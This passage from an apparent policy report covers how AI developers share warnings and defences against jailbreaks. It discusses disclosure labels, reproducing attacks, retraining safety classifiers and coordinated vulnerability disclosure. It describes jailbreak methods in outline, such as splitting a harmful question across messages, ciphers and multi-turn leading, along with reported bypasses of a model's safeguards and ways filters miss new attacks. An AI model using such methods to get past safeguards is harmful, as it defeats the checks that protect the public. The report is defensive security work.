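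Even after the release, many website owners were slow to benefit. InfoQ reports that they spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had worked. A PHP fix takes longer to reach a server than a browser update takes to reach a laptop, as the PHP Foundation's Volker Dusch discussed in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026). Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). This defence was cruder than patching, but it revealed nothing about the flaw.

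The case also weakens Shevlane and Dafoe's assumption that programmers can often create a software patch in weeks and spread it easily. PHP's developers had known of the underlying problem since 2024, and their users were still struggling on the day of the release. Two days after the patches, someone publicly disclosed another serious PHP flaw, and the project was still preparing the fix on 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). For nearly four weeks, attackers knew about the flaw while defenders had no official patch. When a warning is that dangerous without a patch, the two need to come out together.

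An AI company that runs its model on its own servers can change a filter overnight without giving anyone the code. But users can still compare answers from before and after the change. If a chatbot suddenly refuses a narrow set of questions about one laboratory technique, an attacker may guess that the technique matters. A company that publishes its model for download has less control over its fixes, because attackers can compare the old and new versions and people may go on using the old one.

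### Secret defences and outside testing

Published AI defences have often failed against attackers who studied them, which is a reason to keep defences private. But a private defence may have the same weaknesses without its owner knowing, because attackers who find them have no reason to report them and friendly researchers can't examine the defence.

Supporters of open-source software favour publishing a design so that outsiders can find its faults. Swire points out that this depends on three assumptions: the disclosure hardly helps attackers, it leads to better defences, and it spreads those defences to others. Any of these can be wrong. PHP's code is public, yet the memory problem survived in it, and its developers noticed the first signs only while fixing a flaw found in an audit. The auditors could examine the code because it was public, but someone still had to pay for their work.

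A consortium can get some of the same benefit without publishing by giving a defence to a few testers at other member companies, labelling it RED and asking them to break it. These testers know the subject and have their own collections of jailbreaks, but they work for competitors, so a company might prefer an independent firm if the defence reveals much about its product. Either way, testers should know how the defence works. If it holds up only against people who don't, the company is relying on a secret that repeated probing may uncover.

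Keeping a defence's settings secret is easier to justify than keeping its design secret. Outside testers can find a basic fault, such as a filter that reads only one message at a time, even if the filter's exact threshold, say 0.65, is never made public. Keeping the threshold secret slows attackers somewhat, but the defence does not depend on it.

### A procedure for choosing the release level

A company can combine these considerations in a short procedure. Attacks move quickly, so it is better to agree on the steps before the first urgent case.

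1. Split the report into a threat record and a mitigation record. Take each line of each record through the remaining steps.
2. List the people who could act on it. If only a few companies run affected models, contact them directly. If the affected users are strangers, only a public release will reach them.
3. Work out what attackers would gain. Subtract what they already know and what they could learn by probing, and consider how much skill they would need to use the rest.
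4. Check whether defenders can do anything with it yet. If a fix is ready, agree on one release time for everybody. If there is no fix, consider a general warning without a working example.
5. Cut the detail before cutting the audience. A summary without prompts may be safe to send to hundreds of people.
6. Write down why any remaining secret is secret. Swire's follow-up paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates the security motive for secrecy from the wish to beat competitors. A contract may be enough to protect a trade secret, but it is little comfort if the information could help someone culture a pathogen.
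7. Choose a label, add any limits on use and set a date to review them. Decide in advance who can bring the release forward after a leak.

Company A's records show how the answers can differ. The company could label their contents as follows:

| Item | Label | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Threat record* | | |
| General method: splitting a question across messages | CLEAR after review | Attackers know the idea, and small developers outside the group could check for it |
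| Success rates and affected models | AMBER+STRICT | Members can judge the urgency; a public figure would advertise the weakest model |
| Signs that identify the forty accounts | AMBER+STRICT | Members can search for them, but the attackers would change them |
| Working prompts | RED | A few testers need them, and anyone could use them |
| *Mitigation record* | | |
| Which layer changed | AMBER+STRICT | Engineers elsewhere can check for the same gap |
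| Threshold, false alarms and remaining success rate | RED | They help attackers plan and would need adjusting for another model |
| The classifier itself | No release | An attacker could test prompts against it unseen |

The most public item is part of the threat record, and the most secret is part of the mitigation record. For PHP, the reverse was true. Before the release, everything belonged with named recipients. On release day, the patch had to be labelled CLEAR because anyone might be running PHP, but Calif's working attack did not need to be. The right label also changes over time, so Company A should reconsider the label on the prompts once other members have tested their filters.

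Some material suits neither a public report nor a message to six companies. The Frontier Model Forum said in February that it wanted to develop tools and resources for the wider AI safety community that would be too sensitive to release publicly. This is roughly what GREEN is for, provided that the forum defines the community. The forum would also need a way to check who belongs to that community, which is easier with six members than with hundreds of researchers.

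### What companies publish about attacks

The public reports on model copying show how three companies have made these choices for the same kind of threat.

| Company | Actor | Method | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (February 2026) | Named three Chinese developers | Numbers of accounts and exchanges, the copiers' targets and a sample prompt | Stricter checks on certain kinds of account; indicators for other companies and the authorities |
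| Google (February 2026) | No name or country in its case study | Over 100,000 prompts, aimed at the model's reasoning | The ability to make student models worse in real time |
| OpenAI (September 2026) | Operators of one coordinated campaign | Manipulating exchanges with the model, not breaking encryption | Several defences, with test results for some attacks |

Anthropic disclosed the most about the actors. Naming them let other companies look for the same customers, though readers could not check the accusation. It shared technical indicators separately, which matches the Traffic Light Protocol's division between CLEAR and AMBER. Google's case study was less useful to other companies trying to recognise the people responsible.

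All three were more general about their responses. Someone who reads that Google can degrade a student model learns that copying may fail, but not how to avoid the problem. OpenAI went further by publishing the 0.2% success rate that remained for one kind of attack. Company A would restrict its own figure, because its filter still misses one attempt in 25. OpenAI's rate of one in 500 is more likely to discourage attackers, and it helps to sell the product. But a company that publishes only its flattering figures gives a misleading picture of its defences, and may hint to attackers that the unpublished ones are worse.

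These reports also cover only campaigns that the companies noticed and chose to describe, so a reader cannot use them to estimate how many others succeeded.

A public report may not reach the right engineer at a rival company in time, or at all. The Frontier Model Forum's early briefings on members' published reports were one way to address this. Companies can publish a CLEAR summary for everyone and also send a message to the people who may need the details.

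The forum's 2025 report on frontier mitigations described kinds of defence rather than particular attackers. It covered defences such as limiting what a model can do, training it to refuse, detecting misuse and controlling access, and discussed their known limits. A new developer can use such a report to see which layers of defence it lacks, but cannot copy a working filter from it. At this level of detail, most mitigations can be marked CLEAR, as with MITRE's general advice in ATLAS.

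### Laws that require publication

Some developers are now legally required to publish a general description of their mitigations. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks and apply mitigations. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

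Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without undermining the reason for the redaction, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Company A could say publicly that it filters whole conversations and that it has withheld the thresholds to protect public safety.

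In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a detailed account of their risks and mitigations. They also publish a summary where the public needs the information to assess or reduce systemic risks, but may remove details that would weaken a defence or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the underlying duties. Most of the Frontier Model Forum's members have signed the code, but Meta refused.

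Neither set of rules requires developers to publish a classifier or a threshold, but both make it harder for a company to justify silence about which kinds of defence it uses. The California law makes developers describe their mitigations publicly in outline, but it is more protective of information about incidents. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps the individual reports confidential and is to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. A rival that needs the details of an incident quickly will therefore have to get them from the company itself.

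## Turning another company's warning into a defence

Suppose Company B belongs to the same fictional consortium as Company A and has received the threat record on split questions, but not the mitigation record. It now has to decide how urgent the warning is, try the attack on its own model, choose where to block the attack, test the block, release it, and tell Company A what happened.

Anthropic went through most of these steps in public in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method got the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of the researchers' report, it put export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone on 12 June. Anthropic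 tested the method, trained a new classifier against it and restored access on 1 July. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so the two companies had more reason to cooperate than most rivals do.

### Sorting the warnings

A warning can fail before an engineer reads it. The Frontier Model Forum's May brief cautions that a vaguely defined scheme can send its members a lot of information without context or clear relevance. This shows up as a backlog. Information may also reach nobody who can use it because no one has the job of receiving it, and the company may not notice until it finds an attack in its own traffic that it was warned about weeks earlier. Company B should therefore have a named person on duty to read each warning and check that the group's list of covered uses allows the planned tests.

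A company can judge urgency most quickly by searching its own logs for the attack. Ordinary hashes miss reworded prompts, but *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) describes a fingerprint that can catch them. The software removes personal details from a suspicious prompt, converts its meaning into a long list of numbers, reduces each number to a 1 or a 0, and flips some of these at random to make the prompt very hard to reconstruct. The fingerprint scored 0.94 on a measure that accounts for both missed and false matches, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for an older type of private fingerprint.

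A service that receives a fingerprint searches its own logs, flags similar traffic and chooses its own response. Microsoft researchers designed the system for separate AI services within one company, where privacy rules stop the services from sharing users' prompts. Rival companies could use it too, but they would all have to compute fingerprints the same way.

If the logs show nothing, Company B has to judge how much harm the attack could do. After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyberattack jailbreaks, on which it is working with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores:

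- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily attackers can find out about it.

If the first score is zero, so is the overall level. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but every scanner detects it today, so the jailbreak would score zero. The level can also rise, for example when a secret jailbreak leaks, so Company B should reassess a warning if circumstances change.

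Anthropic reasoned similarly about Amazon's report, and concluded that the bypass was minor after finding that several less capable models, including rivals', could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion while its product was suspended, though it says government researchers who tested the safeguards also considered them very strong.

### Reproducing the attack

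Company B next tries the attack on its own model, with and without its classifiers. Testing both ways avoids a common argument about what counts as a jailbreak. When an AI researcher posted an apparent jailbreak of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the method only got the model past its own refusals and did not disable the separate classifiers that guard against the most serious risks. If an attack works only when the classifiers are off, Company B knows that it gets past the model's refusals but that the classifiers still stop it.

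Attacks carry over between companies' models, but not reliably. *JailBound* (2026) tested attacks developed on one open model against other models, without adapting them. The attacks worked between about a fifth and somewhat over a third of the time on three commercial models from 2025, and more often on several open models. *SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak methods, found that even the method that carried over best succeeded on other models less than half the time on average. Real attackers may do better, because they can adjust an attack that fails.

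Even models with nearly the same training have different weaknesses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) compared 150 small models, trying more than 3,000 jailbreak prompts 20 times on each. Pairs of models were scored on how closely they matched in which prompts worked, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Models built from the same run of pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, scored 0.984. Models from separate runs on the same data scored 0.811, not much higher than the 0.779 for models trained on different data.

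The type of attack that worked best on one model was still the best on a model from another training run only 27% of the time. Company A's list of its most dangerous prompts may therefore be in the wrong order for Company B. Company B should also repeat its tests when it trains a new model. But most good attacks still worked across runs. The most effective tenth of prompts on one model succeeded only about 7% less often on a model from another run with the same data. These models had at most a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so the figures may differ for the far larger models that companies sell.

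The main danger at this step is that Company B wrongly concludes its model isn't vulnerable. If a prompt fails 20 times in a row, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. After 200 straight failures, that upper limit falls to about 1.5%. Company B should also reword the prompts it receives. In a hypothetical test, Company A's prompts succeed in 9 of 200 attempts on Company B's model, and reworded versions succeed in 46. If Company B tested only the original prompts, it would badly underestimate the problem.

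A company testing its model against another company's warning should read the model's answers as well as count them, since a model can comply without being much help. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The answers that passed usually contained less detail than a model without safeguards would give. On the sixth question they averaged 6.0 points, against 9.6 for the model without safeguards. The rules may partly explain the gap, because participants could move on as soon as an answer passed.

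### Choosing where to block it

Anthropic says that its response to a jailbreak depends on how widely known the jailbreak is, how much useful information it extracts, and the cost of each possible response and its effect on legitimate users. Anthropic can often adjust a classifier within one to ten days, while a new type of defence may take weeks or months. The layers of defence suit different kinds of attack and fail in different ways.

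| Layer | When it suits | What can go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model complies with a whole class of harmful requests | Retraining takes too long, or makes the model overcautious | The attack still works months later, or the model refuses harmless test questions |
| Classifier | The text gives the attack away | The classifier learns to block the subject, not the attack | Students and professionals in that field complain |
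| Account enforcement | A few accounts do most of the damage | The company closes an innocent account, or attackers open new ones | Customers win appeals, or the same prompts come from new accounts |
| Monitoring | The attack is visible only across many conversations | Staff act too late, or have too many flags to read | The backlog grows |

Monitoring and account enforcement usually act after the model has answered, so they work best against people who need a long series of answers, such as a group developing malware. If a single answer could help someone culture a pathogen, Company B has to block that answer before the user sees it. For the split-question attack, Company B could search for Company A's forty accounts immediately and then retrain its output classifier to read whole conversations.

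Another company might be right to respond differently to the same warning. If its model lacks the knowledge to answer the dangerous question, the company can just monitor the threat. A company that publishes its model for download can't make users run a classifier alongside it, so it has to rely more on training. For an agent that can send emails or run programs, a filter that reads only the agent's answers may miss harm the agent does through those tools.

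Companies also differ in how many false alarms they can tolerate. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The system passed blocked questions to a less capable model, so users still got an answer. Two months later, Anthropic retrained the classifier with more precise rules and cut these diversions by about 85%. A company with only one model would have to refuse such questions, which a medical service could hardly do for two months.

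### Building a classifier from a few examples

A warning may include only a few examples of an attack, while a classifier normally learns from thousands. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to generate more examples. The researchers took six kinds of jailbreak, such as writing a request in a cipher or leading the model on over several messages, and gave the defence one successful example of each. A language model then tried to write 1,000 variations of each kind, applying the same trick to other harmful requests. The researchers used these variations, together with ordinary requests, to retrain a filter that reads users' prompts.

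They tested the filter by placing it in front of three language models. *In-distribution* attacks used the same tricks on new requests, while *out-of-distribution* attacks changed the trick itself, for example from one cipher to another. Retraining cut the success rate of in-distribution attacks by a factor of more than 240 and that of out-of-distribution attacks by a factor of more than 15. After retraining, the filter wrongly refused ordinary requests only slightly more often.

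This result depended on the variations. Without them, about 12% of all the attacks still succeeded after retraining, compared with about 1.3% with the full number. The researchers also tried a defence that needed fewer resources, in which a language model wrote text patterns for a program to search for. These patterns are much like a detection rule that one company might send to another. This defence worked well against the original tricks, but it lost much more of its effect than retraining did when the tricks changed.

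The experiment assumed that someone would soon notice successful jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues also cautioned that rapid response may be inadequate where one harmful answer can do great damage, and that attackers who know how the defence learns could design attacks to exploit it.

Anthropic, where some of the researchers worked, later tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from people who had been attacking its classifiers. It trained on variations of the earlier half and tested on the later half. This split is closer to what a company faces than a random one. The attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30–40 minutes, and evaluating it took another hour or two.

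The Chinese security company Sangfor has used a similar method in a live product, which provides more independent evidence. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that staff describe a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. AI agents then produce about 4,000 training examples, check them and retrain the filter. This takes 16–24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas staff used to need 40–90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats.

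The exception was an attack in a language with little training text. The models that wrote the training examples were weak in that language, so the examples were poor, and staff took over after two failed attempts. The system also handles only single requests or exchanges, so Company B can learn little from its success about an attack spread over several messages. A person must still confirm each threat before retraining begins. Ming and colleagues kept this step partly because it makes the system harder to poison, and a consortium needs the same precaution against false warnings.

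Relying on an existing filter alone is risky. In a small test, *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that a widely used filter blocked 72% of plainly harmful prompts but only 12–50% of attacks using three tricks it had not seen in training. Filters also become less effective over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks from 2023. The detector missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

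A company can slow this decline without outside help. When Piet and colleagues retrained the detector every week on its own past decisions, it missed only 0.3% of attacks instead of 4%, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless requests. But this works only if attacks change gradually. If the detector mistakes a completely new attack for a harmless request, retraining will teach it to treat that attack as harmless. A warning from another company is most valuable against such new attacks, though it is not always necessary. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that also stopped some kinds of attack that were not in their training data.

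### Testing for missed attacks and false alarms

The same filter can be too lenient with one threat and too strict with another. Before retraining, Sangfor's filter caught only 43% of requests for help with gambling. It caught 97% of jailbreaks that used role-play, but it also blocked 67% of harmless role-play. Making the filter stricter would have caught more of the gambling requests but blocked even more harmless role-play. Sangfor instead retrained it on cases that had been difficult for the filter and some that had been easy. The filter then caught at least 97% of both threats and blocked less than 2% of the harmless requests. Training on the difficult cases alone gave worse results.

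Company B therefore needs a set of attacks that it has kept out of training and a set of harmless requests on the same subject. It should also rerun its old tests. Sangfor releases a new version only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier threat.

A random sample of traffic can hide false alarms that fall mainly on one group of users. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 more refusals, too few to show how the filter treats biologists, for example. When Anthropic tested its rapidly retrained classifier on a set of advanced biology questions, false alarms rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

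The number of ordinary requests matters as much as the accuracy of the detection rule. In an invented example, Company A shares a rule with Company B and a much larger member, Company C. The rule catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary requests. Each company faces 1,000 attacks a day.

| | Company B | Company C | Company C with a second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 1 million | 100 million | 100 million |
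| Attacks flagged | 900 | 900 | 855 |
| Ordinary requests flagged | 999 | 99,999 | About 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are real | 47% | 0.9% | 46% |
| Attacks missed | 100 | 100 | 145 |

At Company B, 900 of 1,899 flags are real, so reviewers find an attack about half the time. The rule is just as accurate at Company C, but 0.1% of nearly 100 million is about 100,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is real. If each reviewer could check 200 flags a day, Company C would need about 500 reviewers.

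Company C could pass the flagged requests to a slower, more careful classifier. If this second check keeps 95% of the real flags and only 1% of the false ones, about 46% of the remaining flags are real, and ten reviewers are enough. Company C would also miss 45 more attacks a day. The second check has to make different mistakes from the first. If Company C trained it on the same examples, it would probably keep many more of the false alarms. If companies rely on one shared rule, an attacker who beats it at one company may beat it at all of them.

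*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system that refused 0.05% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added only 3.5% to the computing cost. But at a company with 100 million requests a day, that rate would mean 50,000 refusals a day.

### Releasing the defence

The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long *shadow deployment*, in which a system processes live traffic and engineers record its decisions without acting on them. This lets a company see how a filter would affect its real users before it blocks any of them. It also delays protection, so Company B might shorten the trial to a few hours if the attack is already in its logs.

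Building the classifier may be the quickest part of the work. Anthropic can build one in under an hour but says that deploying it sometimes takes days. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that distribution, integration, cost and limited organisational capacity can delay or prevent the adoption of existing fixes. A small developer, for example, may have to wait for the one engineer who understands its filter.

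After a company releases a defence, the attack may continue in a slightly different form, or ordinary users may see more refusals. Anthropic's new classifier, released in response to the Amazon report, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. When a request is flagged, Fable 5 tells the user and sends the request to an older model.

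Users can report false alarms only if they can see them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic at first hid the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use in developing advanced language models, but later apologised and made them visible. Company B should also keep the previous version of its filter ready. Sangfor trains each new version from the same starting model, not from the last version, so it can discard a bad update completely.

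### Reporting back

Company A's threat record lists other companies' models as untested. Company B can fill that gap by reporting whether the attack worked on its model, whether rewording made the attack stronger, and whether the company found any of the forty accounts. A failed attack is worth reporting too, because Company A can't tell from silence whether Company B fixed the problem, found it irrelevant or never read the warning. Corrections are even more urgent, because other members may be about to close an account that belongs to a legitimate startup.

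Company B may not want to tell its competitors that reworded prompts succeed against its model 23% of the time. It could give a severity level instead of a figure, or report the new wording without its own results. Its account of the fix belongs in a separate mitigation record.

After the Amazon case, Anthropic promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that others can test them independently. This goes further than reporting that a problem has been fixed. But Anthropic promised to share the safeguards with the government, not with other developers, who may face the same attack.

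## When mitigations have to be shared as well

Company B could build a defence from the warning because it had engineers, a few days and control of its own model. A company without these may gain little from a warning alone, so the sender may also have to share part of its own defence.

### Where a warning alone fails

A small developer may read Company A's threat record and reproduce the attack, but have no way to stop it because nobody there can train a classifier. Hospitals and power companies have a similar problem with the software they buy. They can't rewrite it, so until a patch arrives they can only watch it closely, restrict it or switch it off.

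In other cases the flaw lies in a component that many companies use. wolfSSL is an open-source library that secures connections on billions of devices. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in it and built an attack that could forge certificates, which would have let someone run a perfect copy of a bank's website. If every company using wolfSSL had received only a warning, each might have written its own fix, and some of the fixes would probably have been wrong, whereas one patch from the library's maintainers works for everyone.

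Sharing mitigations can also shorten the time that models are exposed. Suppose attackers are already using a jailbreak, and Company A has 4,000 training examples to counter it, while Company B needs a day to generate its own. If Company A keeps its examples private, Company B's model stays exposed for an extra day.

Some responses work only if several companies adopt them. A reseller that loses its accounts at Company A can take its customers to Company B. Proposals that companies jointly delay releases rest on the same reasoning, although they carry far more legal risk than a shared filter.

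The sender rarely has to hand over everything:

| Why the warning is not enough | Least that the sender could add |
|---|---|
| The recipient cannot build a defence | A working classifier, or access to one that the sender runs |
| The flaw is in a shared component | A proposed patch for the component's maintainer |
| Attackers are already using the method | Training examples and the layer to change |
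| The response fails unless others join in | The account rule and the evidence for it, leaving each company to decide |

The sender can keep its classifier secret by running it for the recipient, but this also lets the sender see a competitor's traffic. The recipient's customers might object to that more than the sender would object to releasing the classifier.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

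Software researchers already deliver the warning and the remedy together through *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainer, who writes a patch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the usual convention as publishing the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The deadline discourages maintainers from ignoring reports, and the wait after the patch gives users time to install it.

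Under the Frontier Model Forum's arrangement, a warning can go to every member, but the mitigation usually stays with the company that built it. Coordinated disclosure is almost the reverse, since the warning first goes only to whoever can write the mitigation.

Anthropic is shortening its deadlines for flaws it reports on or after 1 January 2027. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, maintainers will normally have 30 days to fix a serious flaw and 45 days to fix any other. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the target is seven days. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for an extension. After a patch, Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details. The shorter deadlines make sense if AI also helps attackers find the same flaws sooner.

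Anthropic also sends a candidate patch with its report when it can. For a flaw in Mozilla's Firefox browser, it sent a patch that Claude had written and researchers had checked. By the time Anthropic submitted that report, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser, and Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each case.

AI developers have considered a similar process for flaws in their models. Anthropic proposed in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* that developers disclose significant risks "and corresponding mitigations" to each other, and said it was piloting the idea with other labs.

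However, coordinated disclosure depends on a patch arriving. A jailbreak needs a separate defence at each company, and all of these defences may be incomplete. Company A's filter, for example, still misses 4% of attempts. The consortium may wait forever if it holds publication until there is a complete fix, but publishing the full details after 90 days would give attackers a method that still sometimes works.

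Anthropic's policy has a clause that fits jailbreaks better. When a flaw reflects a pattern across many projects, the company aims to notify everyone affected and give every maintainer the information and support to respond before the finding becomes public. A consortium could do the same, using a measurable target instead of a patch. For example, it might publish the general method once every affected member had cut the attack's success rate below 5%, but keep the prompts private. It would still need a deadline, or the slowest member could delay publication indefinitely.

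### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with 11 other organisations, including its competitors Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The partners used Mythos Preview, a model that was then unreleased, to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar one. By late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

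Anthropic also scans open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Reviewed candidates that proved real | 6,009 |
| Reports to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
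| Reports to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. Some reports were only days old, and Anthropic may have missed patches released without a public notice. But a patch does not protect users until they install it.

How quickly flaws get fixed now depends mainly on how fast people can work. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time. When reports are sent without review, maintainers have to do some of the checking themselves. If the unreviewed reports contained the same share of false findings as the reviewed ones, maintainers would have to investigate nearly 190 nonexistent flaws.

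Companies seem to fix flaws in their own code faster than open-source projects do. Anthropic's business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These flaws may have been easier to fix than the open-source ones, so the comparison is rough. Still, it supports Anthropic's explanation that open-source repairs are slow partly because they depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

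Critics have questioned how much Glasswing has achieved. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. The security firm VulnCheck calculated that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer after five months. By November, the share was about 13%.

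Anthropic's public ledger partly addresses the complaint about trust. The company publishes a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When it later releases the details, anyone can check them against the hash. This makes it hard to alter a finding afterwards, but does not prove the flaw was serious.

The US clearinghouse Gold Eagle, announced in July 2026, addresses duplicated work, another part of the problem. According to Claims Journal, the White House's cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the group included developers of open-source models but did not name them. The announcement, as reported, gave no figures on flaws or repairs, so Glasswing is better evidence of the backlog. A clearinghouse can remove duplicate reports and put the worst flaws first, but overloaded maintainers also need patches and people to test them.

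Glasswing has begun to supply some of this help. In May, Anthropic offered qualifying customers' security teams the tools it and its partners had used, including software that maps a program's code, searches it for flaws and sorts the results. These tools help recipients build their own mitigations, which may be more useful than receiving more warnings.

### Companies that favour sharing both

In its Frontier Model Safety Framework, Amazon promises to share threat patterns and indicators, "as well as responses and mitigations where appropriate", through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum.

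The last two words leave the decision to Amazon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management, with results from 8% to 34%. It found that phrases such as "as appropriate" make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. The study assessed only what companies had written. Amazon's promise is therefore good evidence that it accepts the principle, but not that it has ever sent a rival a filter.

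In February, the Frontier Model Forum said it hoped to share more later in the year about its practice documents on dual-use prompts. Guidance like this should transfer more easily than a classifier's threshold, because a rule about which laboratory questions to answer does not depend on how a model works. It also addresses the problem that some customers will move to a more permissive service if one company refuses borderline questions that another answers. But a binding agreement to refuse the same customers' questions could raise antitrust concerns, so the documents are safer as advice that each member may adapt.

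Some companies have gone further and released safety classifiers that anyone can download. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma check prompts and answers for several kinds of harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard checks text against a policy that its user writes, so a medical service and a coding assistant could use the same classifier with different rules. Letting users write the policy removes part of the difficulty of moving a defence from one company to another.

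These classifiers give a small developer some protection on its first day, but attackers can also download them and test prompts against them without being seen. They may also miss new attacks, as the widely used filter in the AdaptiveGuard test did. A published classifier therefore works best as a first check for common harms, with a private classifier behind it for the most serious ones. Company A's filter for dangerous biology questions would be a poor choice for public release, but Company A might share it with one vetted developer that had no other defence.

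### Will companies free-ride?

A company that expects its rivals to share their defences has less reason to pay for its own. Suppose a new filter costs $3 million to build and would save each of six companies $4 million. Each company would gain $1 million by building it alone but $4 million if another company built and shared it, and if all six wait for that, none will have the filter.

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) examines this problem with an economic model of companies that share security information. In the model, each company spends less on security when it can learn from the others, but all of them can still be better protected because they get more security for their money. Without suitable incentives, though, companies try to benefit from the others' spending while withholding their own information. The model is theoretical and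 concerns ordinary computer security, so it does not show how much AI companies would cut their security spending.

Free-riding is also a problem for threat intelligence, since a company has to pay the staff who find a jailbreak. The problem is likely to be worse for mitigations because they usually cost more to develop and are closer to the product. But a recipient like Company B would still have to pay for setting a threshold, testing for false alarms and adding the filter to its system.

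A consortium can reduce the temptation by dividing the cost of a filter among its members, or by giving fuller access to those that contribute. A company could also share its training examples immediately and its finished classifier some months later, which would preserve part of its lead. None of these arrangements should limit what members may build for themselves, given the European Commission's AdBlue case against the carmakers.

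Companies may also share because they benefit when others are safer. Anthropic says the open-source projects it scans support much of its infrastructure, so it gains when their maintainers fix a flaw. An AI developer also gains if a rival's filter prevents a disaster that would bring harsh regulation to the whole industry. This incentive is strongest for serious dangers. For everyday misuse, such as scam emails, a company may prefer to advertise that its product is safer.

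### Will a common defence fail everywhere?

If every farmer in a region plants the same variety of potato, one disease can destroy the whole harvest. Researchers use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for the similar risk when many organisations rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses a mathematical model of employers choosing between job applicants to show that a shared algorithm can make their choices worse overall, even if it is more accurate for each employer alone.

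Filters differ from hiring, and a calculation shows that a shared filter has an advantage and a drawback. Suppose an attacker tries one prompt on six companies' models, and each company's filter misses 4% of attacks. In the middle column, the filters' mistakes are independent.

| | Six separate filters | One shared filter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one company fails | 22% | 4% |
| Chance that all six fail | About 4 in a billion | 4% |
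| Average number of companies that fail | 0.24 | 0.24 |

If a single answer could help someone culture a pathogen, the top row matters most, because the attacker needs only one company's filter to fail. The shared filter does better on that row. The second row matters more for attacks that do more damage as they reach more systems, such as hijacking AI agents at many businesses. Separate filters contain the harm from those attacks.

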